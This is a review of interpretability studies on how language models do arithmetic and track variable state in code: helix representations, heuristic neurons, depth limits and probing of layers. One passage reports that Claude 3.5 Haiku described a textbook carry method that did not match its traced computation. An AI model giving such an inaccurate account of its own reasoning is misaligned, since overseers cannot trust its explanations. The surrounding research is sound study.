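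### Dials, and a rough answer alongside an exact digit

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in how models represent numbers. They studied additions of numbers from 0 to 99, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that got 80.5% of them right. They propose that the activation for a number a is approximately a linear function of nine quantities:

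a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places a number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 are at the same point. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the one with T = 100 gives a rough size. The remaining quantity, a, grows along a straight line. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

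To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on one sum and patched in the helix's approximation of the activation for a number from another sum. Patching in the real activation raised the score of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. So the helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. For integer division by 5, the standard summary did better than the helix. The halving in the worked program is also an integer division, so it may depend on something other than the helix.

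Adding a number on a dial turns the hand forward by that number. For 36 + 59, the hand on the ten-number dial starts at 6 and moves forward by 9, past the top to 5. On the hundred-number dial, it moves from 36 to 95. The straight line then helps to distinguish 95 from 195. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

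GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. When it answered an addition with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the sum required a carry, which suggests that failing to carry wasn't the cause. It seems more likely that the model has the right position on the ten-number dial but isn't precise enough about the size of the answer.

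In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's MLPs with an approximation made of more interpretable units, called features, and traces how these influence one another. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum. Its features for adding something near 57 and for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. A parallel pathway works out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two pathways give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

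When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no such procedure when they traced its computation. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached a direct answer.

### One mechanism or three?

The three accounts mostly describe the same kind of computation at different levels. The helix describes how a network might represent numbers, and the bag of heuristics describes which inputs individual neurons respond to and which answers they promote. Nikankin and colleagues would label a neuron that responds to the ten-number dial a digit-pattern neuron, because it would be active for sums with a particular last digit. A neuron that responds to a stretch of the hundred-number dial would look like a range neuron. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also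 combine a range with a last digit.

There is still some disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent rules that add up in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an intermediate stage in GPT-J with a single representation of the sum, which later layers read. In their patching experiments, a nine-quantity helix for the sum did better at some layers than a 27-dimensional summary. But they could not isolate the step that builds this representation, and a collection of range and remainder neurons might build it.

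The answer may also depend on the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama3.1-8B and think this model probably uses a modified method. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues matched to neurons include remainders after division by 3, 7 and 13, which do not correspond to any of the four dials. The helix therefore probably doesn't fully describe how the Llama models do arithmetic, and the best evidence on code comes from these models.

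### The same neurons in Python

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether the neurons that handle bare sums also calculate when the sum appears in Python or in a word problem. It uses three Llama 3 models with about 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. Every prompt, including the code prompts, contains a single operation on two numbers.

Python was the easiest of the three formats for multiplication. The largest model got 96.9% of products right in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. The smallest got 73.3%, 21.0% and 48.2%, respectively.

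Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Patching every neuron would have taken too long, so they first estimated each one's effect from gradients, which indicate how a small change in the neuron's activity would change the answer's probability. They kept the top 2,000 in each layer, patched them individually, and ranked them again by measured effect. In the largest model, they did this from layer 16 onwards.

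They then measured the overlap between the three lists by dividing the number of neurons on all of them by the number on any of them. The overlap was greatest when they took the top 50 to 100 neurons from each layer, and fell when they included more. The most important neurons therefore seem to be common to all three formats, while the less important ones are more specialised. If the formats shared only a large pool of general-purpose neurons, one would expect the overlap to keep growing as the lists got longer.

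To test whether the shared neurons are sufficient, Naganna and colleagues kept them and replaced the activations of all other late-layer MLP neurons with their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the correct answer's relative score. The score recovered more gradually for multiplication and division as more neurons were kept. To test whether the shared neurons are necessary, they replaced only those neurons' activations with their averages, and the score fell quickly. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

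The shared neurons also do broadly similar work in each format. Naganna and colleagues matched them to the rules from the bag of heuristics, which they grouped into families, such as rules about the range of the result or the remainder of one of the numbers. A neuron can belong to several families. Between any two formats, a neuron's families overlapped by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats. For addition, only 594 of the 784 shared neurons matched any family, so the labels leave out part of what these neurons do.

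### Repairing one format with another

Sometimes a model solves an arithmetic problem written in code but gets the same problem wrong in symbols. Naganna and colleagues collected up to 600 such cases for each operation. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one and left everything else unchanged. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying from word problems into symbols worked about as well, and it corrected around 90% of the division failures. Division results were less consistent when the activations came from code.

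As a control, they patched the same number of random neurons, which corrected almost nothing, so the effect depends on which neurons are copied. They also describe a control that uses activations from a sum with different numbers, but they don't give the outcome in their discussion of the results. If these mismatched activations also repaired the failures, the transfer might only be putting the network into a better state for arithmetic. Otherwise, the activations would have to carry something specific to the sum.

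The transfer doesn't establish Naganna and colleagues' conclusion that failures come from the shared circuit being in the wrong state rather than from different formats using different circuits. Many of the shared neurons respond to properties of the result and promote matching answers, and the successful run has the answer the failed run should have produced. Copying all of them at once may simply insert that answer, which would repair the failure whether the shared neurons had miscalculated or had received the wrong numbers. The transfer does show that these neurons' output works in both formats. The knockout test and the overlap between the lists are better evidence that code and symbols share the calculation itself.

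All the repairs were also to symbolic prompts. None of the main results tests whether activations from a bare sum can repair a failed Python program, though that direction would be more informative here.

### Getting the numbers to the right place

The keep-only and knockout tests leave every attention head intact, so they provide little evidence about how the numbers reach the final position. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had already found in *All for One* that this stage differs between bare sums and code. They looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets Llama-3-8B calculate.

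For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over sums that had the same token in the same place. This removes information about the other numbers but keeps general information about the task. For the next two layers, they let only the final position read from the others, and after that it had to complete the calculation without reading from them again. On sums of the form A + B + C, this reduced network correctly answered 99.5% of those that the full model got right. Two of the heads it relies on are the ones that Nikankin and colleagues found copying the first and second numbers.

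The reduced network also handled sums written in words, but not word problems or Python code. The Python prompt assigns the two numbers to a and b, prints a + b or a − b, and ends with a comment that introduces the output.

| Prompt | Full model, addition | Reduced network, addition | Full model, subtraction | Reduced network, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96.2% | 85.4% | 89.9% | 98.7% |
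| "The sum of A and B is", or "The difference" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem about cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Python | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 2.0% |

The figures for the reduced network are shares of the sums that the full model got right. The reduced network fails on almost all sums in code, which the full model almost never gets wrong.

A plausible explanation is that a program requires variable binding as well as arithmetic. The operator in the Python prompt stands between a and b instead of between two numbers, so the model has to retrieve their values. It might first copy each value to the place where the program uses the variable, much as the small transformer trained by Wu and colleagues passed a digit from one assignment to the next. The reduced network can't do this, because no position except the last can read from any other. But its failure shows only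 that the remaining connections are insufficient. The full model might use the same two layers for code along with others, or copy the values at another stage.

The two results, both from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, are compatible. Naganna and colleagues left the attention heads in place and found that code and symbols share late-layer neurons, whereas Mamidanna and colleagues removed most of the attention and found that the model then failed on code. The simplest reading is that values reach the final position by different routes in code and in symbols, but the calculation is mostly the same. Nobody has tested this directly, and Naganna and colleagues leave routing to future work. One could test it by patching a value where the program uses the variable `a`, before it reaches the final position, and checking whether the shared neurons respond to the new number.

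### A faithful simulation with inexact arithmetic

If this reading is right, a model could follow a program's structure faithfully and still compute each operation with a bag of heuristics. In the worked program, it could find that x is 3, choose the right branch, bring 3 and 5 together, get 8 because range and remainder neurons make 8 more likely, and then use that 8 in the next pass. This would still be stepwise simulation, however the neurons produce each state. The bag of heuristics is therefore not evidence that models guess at what programs do, although a simulation that relies on it can go wrong as operations accumulate. The neurons also differ between operators, which could make a program that redefines + harder for the model to follow.

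Conversely, a model can calculate well but combine operations badly. Mamidanna and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B got 96.2% of A + B problems and 89.9% of A − B problems right, but only 29.6% of A − B + C problems. Doing the two operations in turn with about the same reliability would have given around 86%. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, got 97.7% on A − B + C.

Little of this evidence covers code with more than one operation. Mamidanna and colleagues' longer sums are symbolic, and their success with A + B + C suggests that the model needn't compute A + B at an earlier token and store it there. It might still add the numbers one by one at the final position, or combine all three at once. The Anthropic researchers traced one short piece of code with two operations, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continued with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as an answer,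 but signs of a further multiplication also led later features to use 9 as an intermediate value. This looks like small-scale stepwise simulation, though it is only one example.

A longer sequence of operations creates a timing problem. In Llama-3-8B, the numbers in a bare sum reach the final position in layers 15 and 16, and Naganna and colleagues' probes first read the answer correctly more than half the time at layer 19 of 32. If the next operation needs that answer as an input, the heads that fetched the original numbers have already run, so later layers would have to repeat the process with other heads and neurons. Written reasoning avoids this problem because the model can reuse the same heads and neurons in each forward pass.

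## Can a model carry out a long chain of updates without writing anything down?

A model that answers directly must do all its computation within its layers. If each pass of a loop needed at least one separate layer, a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3-8B, could simulate at most 32 passes. For longer runs, it must combine steps or guess.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC0 in one forward pass. TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a fixed number. The depth of these circuits, meaning the length of the longest path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is, and the number of gates can grow no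 faster than some power of the input's length.

The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length, and that the network's MLPs need little memory. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than is practical.

Some simple programs probably lie beyond this limit. Suppose each line of a program rearranges the values of five variables. Finding the final order is among the hardest problems in another class, NC1, whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers generally assume that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues show that if NC1 does contain such problems, no fixed-depth transformer of reasonable width and precision can track the five variables over arbitrarily long programs. This obstacle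 doesn't arise with three or four variables.

The result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a practical transformer may still solve the same problem perfectly for short programs. It also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, which is why writing out the steps can lift the limit.

### Eight updates in three rounds

Every update in the first worked program followed the same rule, and a network could save layers by combining the updates in pairs. This method also works when the updates differ, as in this program, which rearranges three variables eight times.

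```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b, c = b, a, c    # update 1
a, b, c = a, c, b    # update 2
a, b, c = b, c, a    # update 3
a, b, c = c, b, a    # update 4
a, b, c = a, c, b    # update 5
a, b, c = b, a, c    # update 6
a, b, c = c, a, b    # update 7
a, b, c = c, b, a    # update 8
print(a, b, c)
```

Stepwise simulation starts from 123 and gives 213, 231, 312, 213, 231, 321, 132 and finally 231.

One can instead combine the updates by writing each as a rule, using the letters on its right-hand side. Update 1 is "bac", which means that a gets the value of b, b gets the value of a, and c keeps its own. Update 2 is "acb", which swaps the values of b and c. After both updates, a holds b's original value, b holds c's, and c holds a's, so the two together are equivalent to the single rule "bca".

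| Round | Rules after the round, with the updates they cover |
|---|---|
| Start | bac (1), acb (2), bca (3), cba (4), acb (5), bac (6), cab (7), cba (8) |
| 1 | bca (1–2), acb (3–4), cab (5–6), bac (7–8) |
| 2 | bac (1–4), acb (5–8) |
| 3 | bca (1–8) |

Applying "bca" to 123 gives 231, the right answer. The four combinations in the first round don't depend on one another, so a network can compute them in parallel. Combining T updates this way takes log₂ T rounds, rounded up. This works because the updates can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

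Here the network combines rules rather than program states. The rule for updates 5 to 8 describes how they rearrange the values from any starting order, so the network can compute it without knowing what order the first four updates produce. The network doesn't compute the orders after updates 3, 5, 6 and 7 this way. If the task requires those orders too, the network can do a similar calculation at every line in parallel and still have all eight orders after three rounds.

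Rules take more space to represent than states because a rule has to cover every state the program could be in. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, the network's vectors grow in proportion to the number of possible states, and its MLPs grow with the square of that number. Three variables can be ordered in only six ways, but a 32-bit integer has over four billion possible values. For such a variable, the method is practical only if the rules have a short form. For example, "add 5" and "add 3" combine into "add 8". But the rule from the first worked program, "add 5 if odd, otherwise halve", needs more and more cases as it is repeatedly combined with itself, unless x can take only a few values.

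Loops add another difficulty. In the program above, every update has its own line, so the network can combine different pairs of updates at different token positions. A loop states its body only once, however often it runs, so the network would have to read the number of passes from the text and repeatedly combine the body's rule with itself. The theory and the experiments on trained networks described below concern inputs that spell out every update, so they apply to a loop only if every pass is written out.

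### How deep the network has to be

Liu and colleagues' general construction needs different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed this requirement in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They proved that, for any machine with a finite number of states, a single transformer can compute whether the machine ends in one of a chosen set of states, for inputs of any length. The transformer does this by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ n times, where n is the input length.

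A version that doesn't reuse its layers needs fewer of them:

number of layers = 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 64 updates of one token each need 29 layers and would fit into a 32-layer model, while 262,144 updates need 77 layers and would fit into an 80-layer model. The paper's introduction gives higher limits of 107 and 440,000 updates for these two depths, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. Updates in real code take several tokens each, and a model's layers are also used for other computations, so these figures show only what is possible in principle.

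Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how many layers transformers need in practice to learn to track even permutations of five objects, which are the reorderings that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded how far into a sequence the best network of each depth was still at least 95% accurate. The results closely fit d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the number of updates. Doubling the number of updates therefore takes about five more layers, and a 24-layer network should handle roughly 300 updates. Widening a six-layer network helped much less, with each doubling of its width adding only about seven updates.

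### Shorter shortcuts and where they fail

Some computations need even fewer layers. To find out whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a network can count them with one attention layer and use an MLP to check whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that many finite-state machines have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the run. These are the machines one can build from counters that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and memory cells that the program can overwrite. Such parts can't, for example, track five variables that swap values freely.

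To test whether transformers learn shortcuts, the researchers trained networks with up to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, including those that permute five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The network had seen at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. But training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

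The odd-or-even task shows how such a solution can fail. In training, each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nearly all sequences had a similar number of 1s. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, the transformers' accuracy fell, and it was lowest for counts that had been rare in training. The transformers seem to have learned to count the 1s, but to have learned which totals are odd only for the totals they usually saw. They also did poorly on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one input at a time and updates a stored state, stayed at 100% accuracy in both tests.

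This makes shortcut algorithms harder to distinguish from surface heuristics. Counting the 1s is a sound way to solve the problem, and for ordinary sequences the network responds correctly to every change in the input. But for totals missing from its table of odd and even numbers, it gives wrong answers, much as a heuristic would.

### Which shortcut do trained models learn?

Liu and colleagues didn't claim that their trained networks use the constructions from their proofs. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examined this more closely by training models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement. Most experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 12 layers, on 900,000 sequences.

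Their main test, prefix patching, uses two sequences, A and B, that differ only in the first rearrangement and end in different orders. The researchers run the model on B, but at one layer they replace the activations at the first few positions with those from A. They then check how many positions they have to replace for the model to give A's answer.

With pairwise combination in the eight-update program, information about update 1 is at first only at update 1. After one round, the final position will get it through update 2, and after two rounds, through update 4. After three rounds, the final position already has it. The number of positions that have to be replaced therefore doubles with every round, whereas with stepwise simulation it would grow by one per layer.

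| Mechanism | Positions to replace as the layers go on | What a linear probe should be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise simulation | 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | The states of slightly longer sequences at each layer |
| Pairwise combination | 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | The states of sequences twice as long at each layer |
| Everything at once | Very few, then suddenly all | Every state after a fixed number of layers |
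| Parity first, then pairwise combination | Doubling if the two answers have the same parity; suddenly all if not | Parity early on, complete states later |

The parity of a rearrangement is whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps. In the example, updates 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 each swap two variables, so they are odd. Updates 3 and 7 move all three variables, which takes two swaps, so they are even. Six odd updates give an even result, which leaves only 123, 231 and 312 as possible answers. A model can find the parity by counting the odd updates, without computing any of the intermediate orders, but it needs another way to choose among the three remaining answers.

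Li and colleagues found that some models matched the pattern for pairwise combination and others matched the pattern for computing parity first. They found no evidence that models simulated the updates step by step or computed everything at once, although a fixed number of layers would be enough to do that for three objects.

Several other results support the distinction. In a model that used parity first to track three objects, one attention head paid significantly more attention to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model that used only pairwise combination, no head did this at more than 3% of lengths. During training, parity-first models learned to predict parity over the whole sequence before they learned the exact order, while the pairwise models learned both together.

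Both types of model were nearly perfect up to some length, usually close to the training length, and then got worse quickly. Models that used only pairwise combination generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Those that computed parity first still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right. The parity count was evidently more reliable than the step that completes the answer. Li and colleagues suspect that this step may rely partly on memorisation.

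Changing only the order of the training examples could alter which mechanism a model learned. The type of model and its starting weights mattered more than its size. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn pairwise combination, while those that started from random weights tended to learn parity first. Training a pretrained Pythia model to predict parity before the main task consistently made it use parity first.

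Li and colleagues caution that a model can match one of these patterns without using exactly the corresponding algorithm. They found no stepwise simulation partly because of the task they chose, since a 12-layer network can't process 100 rearrangements at one per layer. It could have processed the first few that way, because it was also trained to predict the order after each of those. But the length of the sequences whose states the probes could recover grew exponentially with depth, which doesn't fit a method that adds one update per layer.

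### A correct answer without the states in between

A probe at the final position of one of these models might find no trace of the order after update 6. As with the first worked program, that wouldn't show the model was guessing, because the model would have used update 6 to work out the combined rule for updates 5 to 8. The parity count also depends on what the updates do and gives exact information about the result.

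To recognise such a computation, researchers have to look for combined rules as well as states. In the example, the second round produces the rule "acb" for updates 5 to 8. Suppose researchers replaced the activation that holds this rule with one from another program, where updates 5 to 8 combine into "cab". If the activation encodes a rule, the model should apply "cab" to 213, the order produced by the original program's first four updates, and answer 321. The other program's first four updates should make no difference in that case, but they should affect the answer if the activation encodes a program state.

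### Evidence from pretrained models

Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for other tasks. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies pretrained models without training them further. It uses the version of the box task in which objects are put into boxes, removed or moved between boxes before the model has to identify what one box contains. The main results come from CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, although the task is in English.

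Tang and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. Probes for where each mentioned object was, regardless of which box the question asked about, were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% by chance. So the model doesn't seem to keep a complete record of the boxes at that token. If the model applied the changes one after another, one would expect probes to detect the box's earlier contents at earlier layers than its final contents, but they did not. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it knows which box matters.

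This is often enough to get the right answer. If no object enters or leaves a box more than once, the contents are everything that went in minus everything that came out, and the order of events doesn't matter. But the models handle removals crudely, by attaching a tag to the object that makes them less likely to name it at all. The tag isn't tied to a particular box, so it could also suppress an object that was removed from one box but belongs in another. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict new kinds of mistakes. The models did make these mistakes, and cancelling the tag partly corrected them.

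Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently from those of Li and colleagues because the text names the objects that each operation affects. Their results don't rule out pairwise combination, though, because the probes tested only for contents, and a model that combined operations into rules wouldn't necessarily represent the box's earlier contents either.

### Evidence from code

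In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the permutation task into Python sessions in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When every command only swapped two variables, the model could keep track if print statements were frequent, but its accuracy fell quickly as the gap between them grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model didn't learn the task.

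The main difference from the successful experiments is probably how often training supplied the correct state. Liu and colleagues gave their models the complete state after every update, as did Li and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also found that transformers may fail to learn the five-object task when training reveals fewer states. Ordinary code rarely shows the values of its variables after each line, so pretraining may do little to teach a model pairwise combination, even if it has enough layers. A transformer that Siems and colleagues trained from scratch on 15,000 sessions also failed. The other experiments used far more data, but a recurrent network did learn the task from the same 15,000 sessions.

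*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which compares different kinds of assignment. In the easiest programs, variables never change. The next programs overwrite them with new constants, and harder ones add to them or swap their values. Two open models with 7 billion parameters did well when variables never changed and got about 90% right when they were overwritten with constants. With swaps, the models did no better than chance at any length, even though the benchmark reports each model's best result across six ways of writing the same problem.

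A lack of layers can't explain this result. The shortest StateBench problems have eight assignments, which make only a few swaps because each swap needs a temporary variable and so takes several assignments. A model with a few dozen layers should have enough even to simulate these problems step by step. These models apparently hadn't learned to use either method on swaps.

Leading commercial models did much better, but fell to chance on increments and swaps once the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These are reasoning models, so their scores don't measure what they can do in a single forward pass. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee success on long inputs. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), only three of ten models solved all five documents with 1,000 room swaps by reasoning alone.

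It is unclear how often ordinary programs need this kind of tracking. For each CRUXEval program, the StateBench paper counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the output. Many programs were sensitive at nearly every step, and many others at almost none. The paper takes this as a sign that the harder kinds of state tracking matter for real code. But a program that adds up a list is sensitive to every number in it, and a network can add them all in parallel. High sensitivity therefore shows that a model can't ignore the steps, but it doesn't show that the model has to carry them out one by one.

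None of these experiments tests for pairwise combination inside a pretrained model that reads code. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) tracks how a model's answers form across its layers on code questions, including ones about loops, but this doesn't show whether the layers combine updates. Prefix patching on Python programs like the one with eight updates would be a more direct test. Researchers would first need a model with accessible activations that can solve such programs without writing out the steps, and the StateBench results suggest that open models with 7 billion parameters may not be able to.

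## What happens inside a code model on loops, branches and function calls?

Most of the experiments on pretrained models described so far used bare sums, lists of facts or boxes. *From Brewing to Resolution* uses short Python programs with loops, branches and function calls, and tracks the answer through the layers of 16 open models. It reports that the answer often becomes readable in the activations many layers before the model can use it, and that models fail at different stages on different kinds of program. Some of these findings depend on generous definitions, and the study tracks only the final answer, not the program's intermediate values.

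### Readable and usable

The researchers generated 24,300 programs in six families of equal size. Depending on the family, a program passes a value along unchanged, does arithmetic in several steps, chooses a branch, does arithmetic across nested function calls, runs a loop, or does the same work as a loop in separate lines. Every answer is a single digit, and the prompt ends just before it, so the model answers directly in one forward pass. The main results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer code model with 7 billion parameters. It got about 46% of the programs right, calculated from the paper's counts.

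At every layer, the researchers took the activation at the last token and tested it in two ways. One test is a linear probe, trained on separate programs. It multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant for each possible answer, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities, a conversion known as softmax:

probability of each answer = softmax(weights × activation + constants)

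The other test, context-stripped decoding, asks whether the model's own remaining layers can get the answer from the activation alone. The researchers insert the activation at the same layer of a second run, whose prompt contains only the closing comment "The value of result is" and no code. The later layers then continue from there. The bare comment already favours some digits, with the likeliest typically about fifteen times as probable as the least likely, so the researchers subtract the scores it produces on its own:

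probability of each answer = softmax(scores with the activation inserted − scores without it)

An activation passes this test only if it contains everything the later layers need, because they no longer have access to the program. It can pass without containing the finished answer. For example, if it held a 3, a 5 and the instruction to add them, the later layers could still produce 8.

Moving an activation into a different prompt might itself cause failures. To check this, the researchers kept the original prompt and stopped the closing comment from attending to the code after a given layer. Accuracy varied across layers in nearly the same way as when they moved the activation, with a correlation of 0.978.

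In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe was first right at 14% of the model's depth on average, and the first layer where both tests were right was at 50%. This gap, called "brewing", averaged 10.7 layers. In all 16 models, it took up between 24% and 42% of the depth.

The order of the two points follows from their definitions, because the later one must also be a layer where the probe is right. The size of the gap is doubtful too, because the starting point is the first layer at which the probe gives the right digit, even if it gives a wrong one at the next. A probe that guessed among ten digits at random, independently at each of 28 layers, would be right at least once for 95% of programs. Probes at neighbouring layers tend to agree, which makes chance successes rarer. But the answers are unevenly distributed, so an early probe can do well by favouring common digits. For loops, the average starting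 point is around layer 3. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer to a bare sum in Llama3-8B only from layer 16 of 32, so it would be odd if a similar model had the result of a whole loop by layer 3.

Some of the programs may also require little computation from the probe. The simplest loop that the paper prints adds 0 and then 1 to a total that starts at 0, so the answer is 1 whatever the variables are called. A probe could succeed on this loop by recognising the template.

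How often each test succeeds at all is better evidence of a difference between readable and usable answers. On nested calls, the best probes are right 63% of the time on average across the models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answers only about 30% of those programs correctly, and its stripped decoding peaks at 35% to 40% on nested calls and arithmetic. Either the models contain answers they fail to use, or the probes infer some of the answers from other cues.

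### Answers that form and get lost

The researchers sort the programs by what happens after the probe first succeeds. A program is Resolved if some layer passes both tests and the model's answer is right, and Overprocessed if some layer passes both tests but the answer is wrong. If no layer passes both, the program is Misresolved when stripped decoding settles on one digit in the last quarter of the layers, and Unresolved when it doesn't. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the 2.7% of programs for which the probe was never right:

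| Programs | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2% | 22.7% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Loops | 35.5% | 31.1% | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Loops written out | 28.0% | 26.7% | 10.4% | 34.9% |
| Nested calls with arithmetic | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |

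A program can be labeled "Overprocessed" if just one layer passes both tests, so the label may not mean that the model had the right answer and then lost it. When the researchers also required the probe to be at least 30% confident, the Overprocessed share across all 16 models fell by about 21 percentage points, and nearly all of those programs became Unresolved. The distinction between losing an answer and never having a usable one therefore depends partly on the confidence threshold. In 28 of the 112 Overprocessed cases that the researchers examined closely, the model's output wasn't a digit, so the model may have failed at formatting the answer.

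Even on unresolved programs, where no layer passed both tests, the model gave the right digit 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### What the interventions add

To test their categories, the researchers copied the activation from the first layer that passed both tests into a neutral prompt, "The value of x is". The model then produced the right digit in 20% to 44% of cases, depending on the family of programs. With activations from two to eight layers earlier, it did so in 3% to 18% of cases. Something seems to change around that layer, though the experiment nearly repeats the measurement used to choose it. A reliably usable activation should also work more than half the time.

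For Overprocessed programs, mixing the same activation back into a slightly later layer of the same run, at 30% earlier and 70% current activation, corrected 47.8% of the answers on average. The rate ranged from 36.7% for nested calls to 67.3% for passing a value along. Replacing the later activation outright corrected only 10.4%, and scaling the replacement to the later layer's size corrected 31.5%. With the same blend, the model's answers were right more often for Resolved programs than for Overprocessed ones, so the blend did not act as a general improvement that helped only failures.

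The intervention for Unresolved programs mixed the activation from the first layer where the probe was right into the activation four layers before the end. This corrected 22% to 38% of 50 programs per family, while 84% to 100% of Resolved programs stayed correct.

Both repairs have the same weakness, which is that the researchers used the right answer to decide which activation to copy. If they choose a layer because it points to 7, adding that layer's activation later may well push the output towards 7, even if the model never worked out that the answer was 7. The Resolved programs show that blending does little damage, but they don't rule this out. A stricter control would choose a layer that points to a wrong digit and check how often the blend produces that digit.

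In 82 Overprocessed cases, the researchers found a crossover layer, where the wrong digit permanently overtakes the right one. In 65 of these cases, it was among the last six layers. In the 53 cases where attention contributed most to the change, they removed the part of attention's output that favours the wrong digit over the right one, from the crossover layer to the end. This corrected 18.9% of the answers, while removing a random direction at the crossover layer corrected none. The low success rate is more striking than this difference, because the removed part favours the wrong digit by definition. The late change also appeared in other model families, but in Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models it came mainly from the MLPs, so the models don't seem to share a single mechanism for it.

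### More arithmetic and deeper calls

The two most difficult families fail differently as their programs get longer. When the number of arithmetic steps rises from two to four, the Resolved share falls from 42.6% to 12.6%, and the Overprocessed share rises from 25.4% to 47.5%. The share of programs in which some layer passes both tests falls only from 68% to 60%. By the paper's definitions, the right answer still becomes usable at some layer in most programs, but it is more often lost before the output.

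One kind of program in this family combines a loop with a branch. It goes through a list, multiplying a running total by each item above a threshold and adding 1 to the total for each other item. 14.4% of these programs were Resolved, the lowest share in the family. Of the arithmetic programs, they are the closest to the worked example with x, where each pass also depends on a condition.

The model does even worse on nested calls. With one function call, 61.1% of programs are Resolved, but with three nested calls only 2.5% are. The Unresolved share rises from 19.1% to 57.4%, and the researchers conclude that the main difficulty is making the answer usable, but their other figures complicate this conclusion. Some layer still passes both tests in 40% of the programs with three calls, and almost none of these end up Resolved, so the Overprocessed share must have risen too, from about 17% to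 about 37%.

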